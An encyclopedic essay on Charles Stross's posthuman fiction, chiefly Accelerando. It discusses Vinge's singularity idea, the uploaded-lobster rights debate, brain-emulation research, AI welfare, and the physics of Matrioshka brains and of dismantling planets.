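# Charles Stross's fiction of posthuman economic succession, from Accelerando's Vile Offspring to corporations as slow AI

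## The novels, their author and the ideas behind them

Charles Stross (born 1964) is a British science fiction writer. Between 2001 and 2013 he published several novels in which artificial minds, or human minds copied into computers, replace human beings. In the best known, *Accelerando* (2005), the newcomers do business so much faster and better than people that people lose their place in the solar system's main economy. This can be called economic succession, in which one kind of agent replaces another as the main holder of resources through competition rather than war. In *Singularity Sky* (2003) and *Iron Sunrise* (2004) a superhuman AI imposes a single law and enforces it, and in *Saturn's Children* (2008) and *Neptune's Brood* (2013) robots carry on after humans have died out. Stross later argued against belief in the singularity, the idea behind the earlier books, and described ordinary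 corporations as artificial agents that already pursue goals of their own.

### The singularity, uploads and posthumans

SF Encyclopedia's *Stross, Charles* ranks Vernor Vinge's idea of the singularity as the most important influence on Stross's career. Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, set out the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He predicted that technology would produce minds more intelligent than human ones within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He described four ways it could happen. Engineers might build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, or a large network might wake up together with its users. People might become so closely coupled to their machines that the combination counts as superhuman.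 Or biologists might improve the human brain itself. The first three depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates mainly on hardware's steady improvement.

The rest of Vinge's argument is that smarter minds make faster progress, including in the design of minds, so each generation can build an even smarter one in less time. He credited this step to I. J. Good, who had written in the 1960s of an "intelligence explosion". Vinge himself drew a comparison with evolution. Natural selection tests a change by letting animals live or die, while humans can run a "what if" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations much faster than humans do would open a world as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. Vinge called the event a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded and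 a new reality rules".

The singularity is a predicted point at which minds smarter than humans make the future impossible for humans to foresee. John von Neumann had already used the word in the 1950s, apparently for accelerating progress in general, but Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential because he thought progress without it would bring only a glut of technical riches.

Vinge argued in the essay that competition would stop governments from preventing the singularity. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that bans it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He thought that safety rules inside the machines would fail for the same reason. Rules strict enough to work would make a machine weaker, and competitors would prefer a stronger one. In *Accelerando*, Stross imagines this competition continuing after humans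 can no longer keep up.

Vinge also described what would prove him wrong. If single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed, the computers of the early 1990s might have had as little as one ten-billionth of the brain's computing power. In that case, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate its increasingly complex design work, and no runaway would follow.

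The terms "upload" and "posthuman" also recur in the novels. An upload is a mind that runs as software on a computer that holds a detailed copy of its nervous system. A posthuman is a mind that descends from humans or was made by them, but is not human in body or ability. Vinge called the time after the singularity the "Post-Human era" and considered the physical extinction of humanity one possible outcome, though perhaps not the scariest.

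### Stross and the making of the books

*Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky* (Lebkowsky, 2003) is a discussion from the WELL, an early online community. Lebkowsky introduced Stross in October 2003, and the novelist Cory Doctorow and other members questioned him for several weeks. Stross told them that he had wanted to write since he was eight or nine, but had taken the usual advice to find a day job first. He qualified as a pharmacist in 1987. He slept badly whenever he suspected he might have poisoned somebody, and he decided to leave when the police staked out his shop for a second time, expecting an armed robbery. In 1989 he went back to university for a one-year conversion degree in computer science.

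He then spent about four years as a technical author, moved to Scotland and joined a string of internet start-ups. He joined the last of them, Datacash, as its first programmer two weeks before the company existed. Early in 2000 he accepted a job at an internet provider that was about to float on the stock market. The dot-com bubble burst while he was working out his notice, and the new job disappeared. He lived on computer journalism, much of it about Linux, while he moved into fiction.

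Stross has traced the *Accelerando* stories to his time as a programmer in the dot-com boom, and the first of them is full of patents, venture capital and companies that create subsidiaries faster than the tax authorities can serve demands on them. He also knew the people who took the singularity most seriously. On the WELL he called himself a "fellow-traveller" of the extropians, a movement that hoped to overcome human limits through technology. He said he had no quarrel with their goals but found some of their proposed methods dubious.

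Stross's recollections of dates are not always consistent. He told the WELL that he sold *Singularity Sky* in 2001, and later told the magazine *Lightspeed* that it was around 2000. The record for *Accelerando* is firmer, since the book itself (Stross, 2005) lists nine stories in the American magazine *Asimov's Science Fiction* and gives 5 July 2005 as the day Ace Books published it.

| Part | Chapter | Issue of *Asimov's* |
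|---|---|---|
| 1. Slow Takeoff | 1. Lobsters | June 2001 |
| | 2. Troubadour | October/November 2001 |
| | 3. Tourist | February 2002 |
| 2. Point of Inflexion | 4. Halo | June 2002 |
| | 5. Router | September 2002 |
| | 6. Nightfall | April 2003 |
| 3. Singularity | 7. Curator | December 2003 |
| | 8. Elector | October/November 2004 |
| | 9. Survivor | December 2004 |

Stross said on the WELL that he wrote "Lobsters" and finished *Singularity Sky* in the same period, 1998 and early 1999. He therefore developed his two ways of handling the singularity together, though the order of publication obscures this. *Accelerando* took him five years. Kirkus Reviews called it a fix-up, the publishing term for a novel assembled from stories. Stross joked that his publisher was so allergic to fix-ups that officially the book was not one. It still reads like one, because years pass between chapters and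 much of the history happens in the gaps.

### The plot of *Accelerando*

Part 1 begins in the 2010s and follows Manfred Macx, who gives away ideas that make other people rich and lives on their gratitude. In "Lobsters", a caller who claims to be a Russian AI and wants to defect turns out to be a group of uploaded lobsters. Manfred finds them work as the crew of the investor Bob Franklin's space project. His former fiancée Pamela, who works for the US tax service, coerces him into marriage and fatherhood. In "Troubadour", set three years later, they are divorcing, Manfred is in Rome with a plan to "set the companies free", and their daughter Amber is born. In "Tourist", a mugger in Edinburgh steals the devices that hold Manfred's memories, while his robot cat, Aineko, begins to decode a signal from outside the solar system.

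Part 2 follows Amber. In "Halo" the teenager uses a legal trick to escape her mother, enslaving herself to a shell company, and then founds her own state near Jupiter. In "Router" uploaded copies of Amber and 62 others travel three light-years in a ship the size of a Coke can to reach an alien communications device. In "Nightfall" they find a Matrioshka brain (nested shells of computers around a star) beyond the device. Predatory corporations have outlasted its builders.

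In Part 3 the travellers come home. In "Curator", humans live in floating cities on Saturn, while posthuman minds that the characters call the Vile Offspring run the inner solar system on Economics 2.0, a way of allocating resources that unmodified humans cannot take part in. Amber meets Sirhan, the son of the version of her that stayed behind. In "Elector" she campaigns on a plan to flee and loses, but the lobsters offer uploads passage on their ships in return for exploring and mapping. "Survivor" takes place centuries later in habitats between the stars, when the solar system is, in Stross's phrase, "off-limits to meatbodies". Aineko returns with an offer for Manfred. Stross later said he had told the story from Aineko's viewpoint.

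### The other four novels

*Singularity Sky* is a space opera in which a superhuman AI called the Eschaton forbids time travel in its own past. A backward-looking monarchy, the New Republic, sends a fleet against the Festival, visitors who have showered one of the Republic's colonies with self-replicating machines. Stross modelled the campaign on the Russian Baltic Fleet's disastrous voyage to Tsushima in 1904 and 1905.

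*Iron Sunrise* is a grimmer sequel that begins when an artificial supernova destroys a colony world. Stross told the WELL in advance that its villains would be Nietzschean "space nazi types" instead of the first book's conservatives.

The heroine of *Saturn's Children* is a robot designed for sex with humans. Stross explained in *Charles Stross*, a 2008 interview with Locus, that she came off the production line the year after the last man died. He gives the surviving robots an aristocracy whose members look like caricatures of their "dead Creators".

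*Neptune's Brood* takes place long afterwards, when trade between stars depends on slow money, a currency that takes years or decades to change hands. The system turns out to be less stable than it seemed because, according to the SF Encyclopedia, swindlers have got round its safeguards with a fake planetary colony.

### The singularity as a writer's problem

Vinge suspected that science fiction writers were the first to feel the singularity. Those who tried to work out in detail what technology would do met "an opaque wall across the future", and the point beyond which they could not predict was getting closer. Even interplanetary empires now seemed to belong to posthumans, as only galactic ones once had.

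Some of the difficulty is technical. A plot needs characters whose choices matter and make sense to the reader. After a singularity, the most powerful characters are minds that no human author can think like, and the human characters may no longer decide anything important. A writer who still wants people in spaceships centuries from now therefore has to explain either why the superhuman minds never arrived or what leaves humans room to act.

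Stross said on the WELL that the singularity "forms a perilous crack across the road forward for any writer of space opera", and he called the Eschaton a tap-dance around it. In *Singularity Sky* the singularity has already happened, and the Eschaton is the mind that came out of it. It cares chiefly about stopping people from sending messages into the past, so human politics can continue. That prohibition also deals with a difficulty in the physics, since under relativity a ship that travels faster than light could deliver a message before anyone sent it.

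Vinge had also needed a device. His space operas divide the galaxy into Zones with different limits on technology, and he told the online magazine Strange Horizons that the Zones were a gimmick that gave him "a very tunable restriction on progress". Neither device is a forecast. Stross called *Singularity Sky* "not very" plausible, and counted the Eschaton and faster-than-light travel against it.

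He thought *Accelerando* a bit more rigorous because it starts close to the present and then advances with the computing power of the solar system, measured in MIPS (millions of instructions per second) per kilogram, in steps of a factor of ten. Stross said that he took this scale from a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. An author can use it to date the arrival of very powerful computers, but not to work out what the minds inside them would want or do. In practice, Stross deals with this by choosing whom the reader follows. By Part 3, the story stays mostly with the refugees around Saturn, who understand the minds of the inner system little better than the reader does.

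One participant on the WELL suggested that the singularity explained why fewer writers were setting stories in the next century or two. Stross agreed only in part. He replied that even someone who believes AI is impossible will struggle to describe the world twenty years ahead. A computer scientist of 1960 could understand the design of Stross's mobile phone, but would have trouble grasping how such phones had changed social life. Almost all science fiction writers of the 1970s failed to foresee the personal computer. Bruce Sterling's *Schismatrix*, which Stross counted among the great science fiction novels of the 1980s, never mentions nanotechnology, because the book that made the idea famous had not yet come out.

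These examples weaken the case for a singularity more than Stross said at the time. If ordinary social change can defeat a twenty-year forecast, the wall that writers felt is poor evidence that superhuman minds are coming. Vinge needed separate evidence for that, and he relied mainly on the trend in hardware. Stross doubted that trend too, and in the same reply he judged Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, "close to topping out". Vinge had said to expect hardware to level off in the early 2000s if no singularity was coming.

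Stross was also cautious about Vinge's suggestion that closer ties between people and machines could lead to the singularity. This could upend everything, he said, but somebody would first have to find out what intelligence is. He said Google made him better at some kinds of research but would not help him use a lathe. In 2008 he told Locus that science fiction writers took too many of the genre's stock ideas for granted, and he listed artificial intelligence and the singularity alongside faster-than-light travel as "still speculative".

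## The uploaded lobsters and the rights of digital minds

The lobsters first reach Manfred Macx through a disposable phone that a courier hands him in Amsterdam. A voice with a heavy Russian accent claims to be the former KGB, says it learned English from children's television and asks for help to defect. Manfred suggests that it post a copy of itself on a file-sharing network, where nobody could delete it. "Am not open source!" the caller protests. "Not want lose autonomy!" Manfred takes the caller for a leftover of the Cold War and throws the phone into a canal.

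When it calls again the next day, Manfred asks better questions. The caller is a group of California spiny lobsters whose nervous systems a company called Bezier-Soros has copied into a computer cluster. There they absorbed an expert system (an older kind of AI program that works from stored rules) and used it to become self-aware and reach the internet. They also broke into the website of the Moscow Windows NT User Group, which explains their accent. They want to be far from humans before the singularity. Stross calls them "a dim-witted collective of huddling crustaceans", lost on a network full of cat-food advertisements. Manfred pities them, then realizes that he too will one day be an upload, out of his depth in a world that others have built. He decides that the Golden Rule obliges him to help.

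The investor Bob Franklin needs a crew for a self-replicating factory he wants to put on a comet. Once the comet is more than two light-minutes away, any correction from Earth will arrive at least four minutes after a fault. The trip takes fifty years, humans cost too much to send, and Franklin doubts that his people can write a good enough AI within the decade. Manfred offers him the lobsters. Manfred also wants time on the deep-space tracking network so that he can beam a copy of them, as insurance, towards the Andromeda galaxy, where astronomers think they have seen alien computers.

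Franklin assumes he will buy the rights from the lobsters' maker, Jim Bezier, but Manfred has already blocked that. He patented the use of lobster-derived pilots for spacecraft that morning and gave the patent to a foundation, so Franklin can either offer the lobsters an employment contract or do without them.

### The Moravec operation

Manfred calls the technique that produced the lobsters the Moravec operation, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that replaces a patient's brain with a simulation, layer by layer, while the patient stays awake. Manfred's version goes neuron by neuron, and he gets through it in two sentences. Spelled out, it runs like this:

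1. Choose one neuron in the living brain and map its synapses, the junctions through which it exchanges signals with other cells.
2. Write a simulation of the neuron that gives the same outputs as the real one for the same inputs.
3. Remove the neuron and put microelectrodes in its place. They carry incoming signals to the simulation and deliver its outputs to the neighbouring cells.
4. Do the same to the next neuron. As the work goes on, more and more of the signals pass between simulated cells and never leave the computer.
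5. When no living neurons remain, the simulator holds a working copy of the whole brain.

The order of the steps matters to whether the lobster survives, because the nervous system keeps working throughout and nobody can point to one neuron whose removal ended the animal and started the program. That does not prove that the lobster's experience survives, since small losses can add up. The procedure guarantees the same outputs, but if feeling depends on living tissue, it could fade away without changing them.

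The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 1995 that a person's experience is unlikely to fade while their words stay the same, because that person would be badly wrong about their own mind despite reasoning normally. His argument is harder to apply to an uploaded lobster, which has no language to describe its experience until it absorbs an expert system.

Later in the novel, people upload differently. The travellers on Amber's starship were awake when technicians copied them, and according to Stross most of the originals are still alive back home. That process makes a second person, whereas the Moravec operation leaves no original behind.

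### What the lobsters are owed

In the bar where they settle the deal, Manfred argues with Franklin and Pamela about what the lobsters are. He uses two arguments without distinguishing between them. One is that the lobsters are sentient, meaning that they can feel things such as pain or fear, and so have claims of their own. This argument depends on three premises.

- Living lobsters are sentient.
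- A close enough copy of a nervous system keeps whatever sentience the original had.
- Anything sentient has some claim on how others treat it, whatever it is made of.

Manfred states the conclusion without defending its premises. Franklin sees the lobsters as a ten-million-neuron network attached to a "syntax engine" and a bad knowledge base, and is "not even sure they are sentient".

The size of the network proves little unless Franklin can say how many neurons are enough, and why. (Biologists usually estimate that a lobster has about 100,000, so his figure would match roughly a hundred lobsters combined, though Stross does not explain it.) His remark about the syntax engine is a better objection. Everything the lobsters say reaches Manfred through software they absorbed, and a language program could produce "Swim away! Must escape" without wanting to swim, so their pleas are weak evidence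 that they feel anything. The copied nerve tissue is better evidence, but only if a lobster in a tank feels something. If it does, attaching a language program gives no reason to think that the feeling stopped.

Bezier has also been uploading cats, and he hopes to give them to the Pentagon as guidance systems for smart bombs instead of paying the tax he owes. The system would make each target look like a mouse or a bird. Manfred asks Pamela how she would like to wake a thousand times inside a bomb, take the target for her heart's desire, and die. Pamela objects that the kittens are only software and could be restarted on other hardware, so the argument about killing does not apply. "So?" says Manfred, and he moves on to the uploading of humans.

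Manfred could have used his own example to reply that Pamela's point weakens the charge of killing but makes the charge of cruelty worse. If killing is bad because it is permanent, a reliable backup removes much of what is bad about it. But somebody has to keep the file and choose to run it, and Manfred expects that nobody will let the kittens run free, because they would grow into dangerous cats. Restarting a kitten also doesn't undo what it felt on the way down. If each flight lasts ten minutes, a thousand restarts from the same file add up to about a week of experience, all of it from the last ten minutes of a life.

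Much later in the book, the law of the human settlement on Saturn makes a similar distinction. It lists murder among acts that are "merely stupid", since the killer has to pay for the victim's new body, but it treats forcibly halting a mind as a serious crime.

Pamela also argues that Bezier's tax bill of thirty million dollars would pay for lifetime nursing care for a hundred pensioners, or $300,000 each. Manfred never answers this argument, saying only that it is time to take a rain check on utilitarian philosophy. The sentience argument gives the kittens some claim, but it does not establish how much that claim should weigh against the pensioners'.

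### The precedent argument

"That's what they'll say about you, Bob," Manfred tells Franklin. He worries about the precedent, and that if nobody treats the lobsters as people, nobody will treat later uploads as people either. He concedes that he is not mainly asking for lobsters to count as the equals of humans.

- Companies will soon upload human beings. Manfred expects it within a couple of years and knows of six other firms working on uploads.
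- Whoever deals with those uploads will follow the rule that people adopted for the earliest ones.
- A rule that makes uploaded lobsters property will cover uploaded humans too.
- Uploaded humans should not be property.

None of these depends on what a lobster feels, so someone who thought lobsters felt nothing could accept all four and still give them a contract. Kant defended kindness to animals in much the same way, arguing that people who are cruel to animals become harder towards other people.

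The precedent argument therefore holds even if lobsters turn out not to be sentient, but it fails if no upload, not even a human one, can be sentient. Franklin's upload would then be an elaborate recording of Franklin, with no interests to which the fourth premise could apply. A court might still let the recording hold property, as it lets a company do, but only for convenience.

The third premise is the easiest to attack. The law already lets people kill lobsters but not each other, and courts have never had trouble distinguishing the two. A judge could likewise decide an upload's rights by the species it came from. The danger therefore lies more in the reason for the decision than in the decision itself. Franklin would not be threatened by a ruling that he may own the lobsters because they are lobsters. But the reason he gives is that they are "just software", which will be equally true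 of him once he is uploaded.

As for the second premise, Glenn (2022), in *Hadron Age SF (42)*, credits Manfred with helping to establish a legal precedent for AIs and uploaded minds, but the chapter contains no court or ruling. When Franklin says he will talk to the lobsters, Manfred controls a patent Franklin needs and has just reminded him that his own body will fail some day. A private contract binds only its parties, though it may start a custom. The scene is poor evidence that the argument would persuade someone who had nothing to lose.

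A generous rule for recognizing minds also creates problems. On Saturn, the ability to ask for citizenship is one of the legal tests for sapience. The posthumans of the inner system start sending resimulated people, copies of the historical dead reconstructed from records, and eventually about one arrives every second. At that rate, the newcomers would outnumber the settlement's six million residents within ten weeks. Manfred fears that some of them are traps. Amber still refuses to put them in storage, because the next step would be to deny them the vote, and her society rests on the idea that less capable minds, among which she counts her own, deserve consideration. Humans now need the principle that Manfred wanted for the lobsters, but they have no way to make the posthumans accept it.

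### The lobsters and Franklin in later chapters

Franklin is among the first people to need the precedent. By "Tourist", set some eight years after the deal, a brain tumour has killed him, and followers called the Franklin Collective take turns running a partial recording of his mind in their own heads. Manfred now works for Gianni Vittoria, an Italian politician campaigning for an Equal Rights Amendment that would let every sapient being vote and own property. Gianni traces the campaign to Manfred's "crustacean rights". He asks where everyone will be in fifty years if uploads fall under copyright instead of civil rights. He is ready to offer Franklin's recording the right to manage its own affairs as if Franklin were alive.

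The Collective opposes the amendment. Its members say that one person, one vote makes no sense when minds can merge, and ask whether the vote should go to each body or to each individual. Manfred half agrees. He points out that people who paid to have their heads frozen got no civil rights, because the law did not recognise a death that might be reversible. He wants a new legal concept of a person that could also cover sentient companies and people who leave a group mind. The Collective is willing only to discuss a provisional framework.

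The lobsters thrive on their comet, where they help detect an apparently artificial signal from outside the solar system. Franklin's network also beamed a copy into space, and that copy fares badly. Aliens pick it up and send back a message designed for a lobster's nervous system. Human experts fail to read the message, but Aineko, whose robot brain may contain stolen maps of a dead kitten's brain, gets it to work on the 741st attempt by running it on simulated lobster neurons.

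When Amber's ship reaches the alien device, a trade delegation comes aboard in the bodies of giant lobsters. These visitors, whom Stross calls the Wunch, are scavengers disguised as lobsters using the broadcast copies. The lobsters' copy survived, but someone else got the use of it, which is what they feared when they refused to go open source. Pamela's confidence in backups overlooks the risk that anyone who can restart a mind can also capture it.

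The real lobsters return in "Elector". One of them is a starship three kilometres long, shaped like a crustacean. Lobsters do not use individual names, so Manfred introduces it as Something Blue. The lobsters have fetched the seed of an alien router and are trying to hatch it in the outer solar system. This time the humans need a way out, as the lobsters once did.

### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

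The researchers in the novel begin with the stomatogastric ganglion, a real cluster of about 30 neurons that controls the muscles of a lobster's stomach. It keeps producing its rhythms in a dish, and physiologists have studied it for decades. Even this small circuit poses a problem for the Moravec operation. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Prinz, Bucher and Marder ran more than 20 million versions of a simplified model of one of the ganglion's circuits, each with different settings for the cells and synapses. Hundreds of thousands produced a realistic rhythm. A simulation can therefore match a neuron's output with the wrong settings, then go wrong when conditions change. "Identical outputs" would have to mean identical in every condition the animal might meet.

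*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reviews twenty years of work on copying brains into computers. It defines a brain emulation as a model that aims to match a brain's parts and its internal cause and effect at a chosen level of detail. Building one takes recordings of the brain's activity, a map of its wiring and a digital model that combines them. The Moravec operation does all of this at once, on a living animal, and can check each simulated neuron against the real one before replacing it. Researchers today mostly map the wiring from dead tissue under an electron microscope and record the activity in other, living animals. The paper reports that nobody has yet recorded the whole brain of any organism at the level of single neurons, and it regards data as the main obstacle, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

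The nematode worm has 302 neurons. According to *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), researchers have only recently begun to simulate its whole brain, after years of failure, and the simulations are imperfect and cover few of its behaviours.

Research on fruit flies has advanced faster. Models from 2019 and 2022 included only about 14 to 15 percent of a fly's neurons and guessed many of the connections from which cells lay close together. As Zanichelli and colleagues explain, these models could therefore predict little about what a particular neuron would do. Researchers have since published complete wiring diagrams. *FPGAFly* (2026) describes running a 166,700-neuron fly diagram on a single reprogrammable chip, the kind Franklin planned to use for all the critical electronics in his factory. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit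 Fly* (2026), the wiring diagram forms part of a controller that moves a simulated fly's body. Both programs use a fly's wiring, but without a recording of a whole living brain, nobody can check neuron by neuron whether they also reproduce its activity.

Franklin's ten-million-neuron crew would be about sixty times the size of that fly diagram. Zanichelli and colleagues think it increasingly plausible that animals with fewer than a million neurons could be faithfully emulated, perhaps within the decade, for at most a few hundred million dollars. For larger brains, checking the map becomes the main expense. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for the mouse, which has 70 million neurons. Imaging the brain would cost $200–300 million, and paying people to correct the computer's tracing of the connections would cost another $7–21 billion. At that rate,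 $100 to $300 a neuron, proofreading the lobsters' map would cost one to three billion dollars. Better software could greatly reduce this, since nearly all of it is human labour.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation "likely a few decades away". Manfred, in the novel's 2010s, expected human uploads in a couple of years. The delay removes the urgency from his appeal to Franklin, though it does not refute his argument about precedent.

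### Crustacean law and AI welfare

British law has moved towards Manfred's premise that living lobsters are sentient. The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covers decapod crustaceans, the group that includes lobsters and crabs, along with vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses. The philosopher Jonathan Birch and colleagues had reviewed the evidence for the government in 2021 and recommended that the law treat all decapods as sentient. The Act provides for a committee that reports on whether ministers have properly considered animals' welfare when making policy. It does not make a lobster a person or stop anyone from owning one. In the bar, Franklin wants the uploaded lobsters to be property, while Manfred demands that they be free citizens. Manfred also asks in passing whether the kittens deserve "minimal rights", which is closer to what Parliament chose, but nobody takes up the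 question.

The Act does not deal with copies, and no lobster has yet been uploaded. The practical question for researchers concerns AI systems that did not come from any animal. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or strongly agentic in the near future. They urged companies to acknowledge the issue, start assessing their systems and prepare policies. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic began a research programme on the welfare of its models and gave some of them the ability to end persistently abusive conversations. It said it was highly uncertain about its models' moral status.

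Franklin's objection is stronger against these systems than against the lobsters. Zanichelli and colleagues stress that modern AI architectures are fundamentally different from brains, so nobody can argue that a language model feels because it copies something that feels. A language model is closer to the syntax engine without the lobster. It learned from text in which humans describe their feelings, and would probably talk about feelings whether or not it had any. This doesn't show that it feels nothing, but what it says about its feelings is weak evidence, so researchers have to look at how the system works and what else it does.

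Manfred's advice to decide early has a modern defence. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* argues that people have no incentive yet to discount the interests of brain emulations, because useful ones are not imminent. This changes once somebody has a use for an upload, as with Franklin, who needs a crew and starts by trying to buy one. For language models that early period has passed, because companies already sell them.

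## Matrioshka brains and the conversion of planets into computers

The night before he proposes the lobsters as a crew, Manfred tells Franklin that he wants a self-replicating factory in space to convert planets and moons into computronium, matter rearranged to compute as efficiently as possible. He calls Mars "just dumb mass at the bottom of a gravity well", but he would start with light bodies such as the Moon and put the pieces into orbit as a swarm of tiny processors that exchange data by laser. Together they would form a Matrioshka brain, whose shells nest like Russian dolls and each run on the waste heat of the one inside. Franklin finds this rather long-term, and Manfred agrees, guessing that it will take twenty or thirty years.

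### Dyson's swarm and Bradbury's shells

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that a civilization whose energy use kept growing might eventually surround its star to catch all the light. He credited the idea to Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937), and *Dyson Spheres* (Wright, 2020) traces its later history. Dyson was giving astronomers something to look for, because the star's energy must eventually leave as heat, whatever the civilization does with it, so the star should glow in the infrared. Many readers imagined a solid shell, and Dyson wrote again to explain that this was "mechanically impossible" and that he had meant a loose swarm of objects on separate orbits. The star's gravity exerts no net force on a uniform shell around it, so nothing would hold the shell in place and a small push would set it drifting into the star, a problem that Manfred's free-flying processors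 avoid.

Dyson had imagined his swarm as a place to live, and Robert Bradbury, a member of the extropians' mailing list, proposed filling it with computers. In *A minor point on the history of Matrioshka Brains* (2004), Bradbury recalled developing the idea in the late 1990s because he wanted to explore the limits of computing. People on the list had already discussed "Jupiter brains", single giant computers. Bradbury combined Dyson's swarm with Eric Drexler's proposals for building machines molecule by molecule. The idea of nesting the shells came partly from his training in microbiology, where one organism may live on what another produces. He chose a memorable name because he had read how much a good name had helped the idea of black holes. Stross moved in the same circles, and Manfred's speech contains both the swarm and the nesting.

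### How the shells reuse heat

A computer gives off as heat all the energy it takes in as electricity, so the Sun's whole output, 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, can pass through every shell in turn. Each shell gives off the energy at a lower temperature than the last, which makes it less useful.

1. The innermost shell absorbs sunlight, computes with it, and warms up until it radiates as much power as it receives.
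2. A larger, cooler shell absorbs that infrared radiation and computes with it in the same way.
3. The process repeats until the outermost shell radiates into space at a temperature too low for another shell to be worth building.

Each shell spreads the same power over a larger area than the last, so one four times as far from the Sun is half as hot. A complete shell at the Earth's distance would settle at about 390 K, a little above the boiling point of water, while a shell at 10 K would have to be some 1,500 times as far out. *Reversible computing & MBrains*, a mailing-list post from the discussion of Bradbury's paper, places each shell as close in as it can orbit without melting, which keeps messages between processors quick. Different temperatures need different kinds of computronium, such as titanium carbide, diamond or silicon. Another post, *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, estimates that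 nested shells would use 80 to 90 percent of the star's energy, compared with about 30 percent for a single shell.

The astronomer Jason Wright later worked out the thermodynamics in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023), and found that nesting may help if the computers are wasteful. If an operation uses the same energy at any temperature, as it might in a machine far from the physical limits, five shells at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 K could do work equal to about 3.6 times the star's output, because each shell reuses the same energy. A single shell could never exceed the star's output. But in a machine at the physical limit, an operation uses less energy the colder the machine is, and one outer shell can do everything the whole nest does, so inner shells would only add upkeep.

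### From Mercury to the Earth

The novel reports the dismantling in short news bulletins between scenes. *Accelerando as a "Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff" Story*, a 2025 LessWrong forum post that interprets the book as depicting gradual AI progress, collects most of them. The table lists them with the calculated time the Sun's entire output would take to supply the energy needed to pull each body apart. For a uniform sphere of mass M and radius R, that energy is 3GM²/5R, where G is the gravitational constant.

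| Body | Time at the Sun's full output | Progress in the novel |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | 5 minutes | Disintegrating in chapter 7, a smooth, shining sphere in chapter 8 |
| Mercury | 80 minutes | Already solar-powered computers in chapter 5 |
| Mars | 3.5 hours | Disintegrating in chapter 7, gone in chapter 8 |
| Venus | 5 days | Machines spin it up in chapter 5; a debris cloud in chapter 6, gone in chapter 8 |
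| Earth | 7 days | Intact but under threat in chapter 8, gone by chapter 9 |
| Jupiter | 170 years | Posthumans plan to take it apart in chapter 5 and have begun on its moons by chapter 7 |

The narrator remarks in chapter 7 that even all the Sun's energy could not lift Jupiter's mass into orbit "in less than centuries", which agrees with the table. Dyson estimated that taking apart and rearranging a planet of Jupiter's size would take 800 years, a figure cited in *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008). The same bulletin in the novel gives thousands of years for the gas giants in general. That is harder to justify for Uranus and Neptune, each of which would need less than two years of the Sun's total output.

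The builders would not start with the Sun's full output, however. The sunlight that falls on Mercury would take about 330,000 years to supply enough energy to dismantle it. They could shorten this by turning the first fragments into solar collectors and using that power to remove more of the planet. In chapter 4 the number of processors doubles every twenty million seconds, or about seven and a half months. If the collectors multiplied at that rate, dismantling Mercury would take about twelve years. Chapter 4 takes place in the 2030s and chapter 5 in the 2040s, so the novel's timing is reasonable if machines can copy themselves this fast.

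The Earth survives for a while "like a picturesque historic building stranded in an industrial park". By chapter 8 the half-built brain blocks so much sunlight that plants are starving, and a trellis of space elevators around the equator is already lifting material into orbit. People hurry to leave before the Vile Offspring recycle the planet to fill a gap in the shells.

Converting the Earth makes more sense if the Vile Offspring need more memory than if they only want to think faster. The Earth has about the same mass as Mercury, Venus, Mars and the Moon combined, so adding it would double the mass taken from those bodies. Wright calculates that doubling the mass of a complete shell lets it compute only about 20 percent faster, because the extra material makes the shell larger and cooler but captures no more light. The bulletins describe computronium approaching one bit per atom, and at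 that density doubling the mass would double the memory.

### The sums in MIPS

Some online copies of the novel have lost their superscripts, so 10⁴² MIPS appears as "1042 MIPS". Readers who restore the exponents can check most of the figures against one another.

In chapter 2 Stross puts the planets' combined mass at about 2 × 10²⁷ kilograms and the threshold for the singularity at 1 MIPS per gram, or 2 × 10³⁰ MIPS for the solar system. Factories are adding 10²³ MIPS a day, and the narrator expects the solar system to cross the threshold in about eleven years. That would require production to double roughly every eight months, close to the rate in chapter 4. By that chapter the total has reached 10³³ MIPS, or 500 per gram, and in chapter 5 it is about 1,000 per gram. It stays there for a time because most of the remaining matter lies beneath planetary crusts.

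The figures for the power of a human brain are harder to reconcile. In chapter 1, a ten-petaflop processor falls about a factor of ten short of the lowest estimate for a brain. Ten petaflops is 10¹⁶ operations a second, so if one operation counts as one instruction, a brain needs at least 10¹¹ MIPS. But in chapter 2, 45,000 newborn babies contribute 10²³ MIPS, or about 2 × 10¹⁸ each, which is twenty million times as much. The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, since the first is only a lower bound, but the date when machines are due to overtake babies slips. In chapter 1, a day's output of 250,000 motherboards equals 25,000 brains, against 50,000 births. One more doubling would make them equal, and the narrator expects machines to overtake babies in fourteen months. Three years later, in chapter 2, they are still ten months away.

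After that, the figure for a brain's computing power stays roughly the same. In chapter 4, nine billion people provide 10²⁸ MIPS, or about 10¹⁸ each. The narrator makes a smaller slip in the same bulletin, giving a total of 10³³ MIPS for a thousand trillion processors that are each a tenth as powerful as a brain. The total should be 10³² MIPS.

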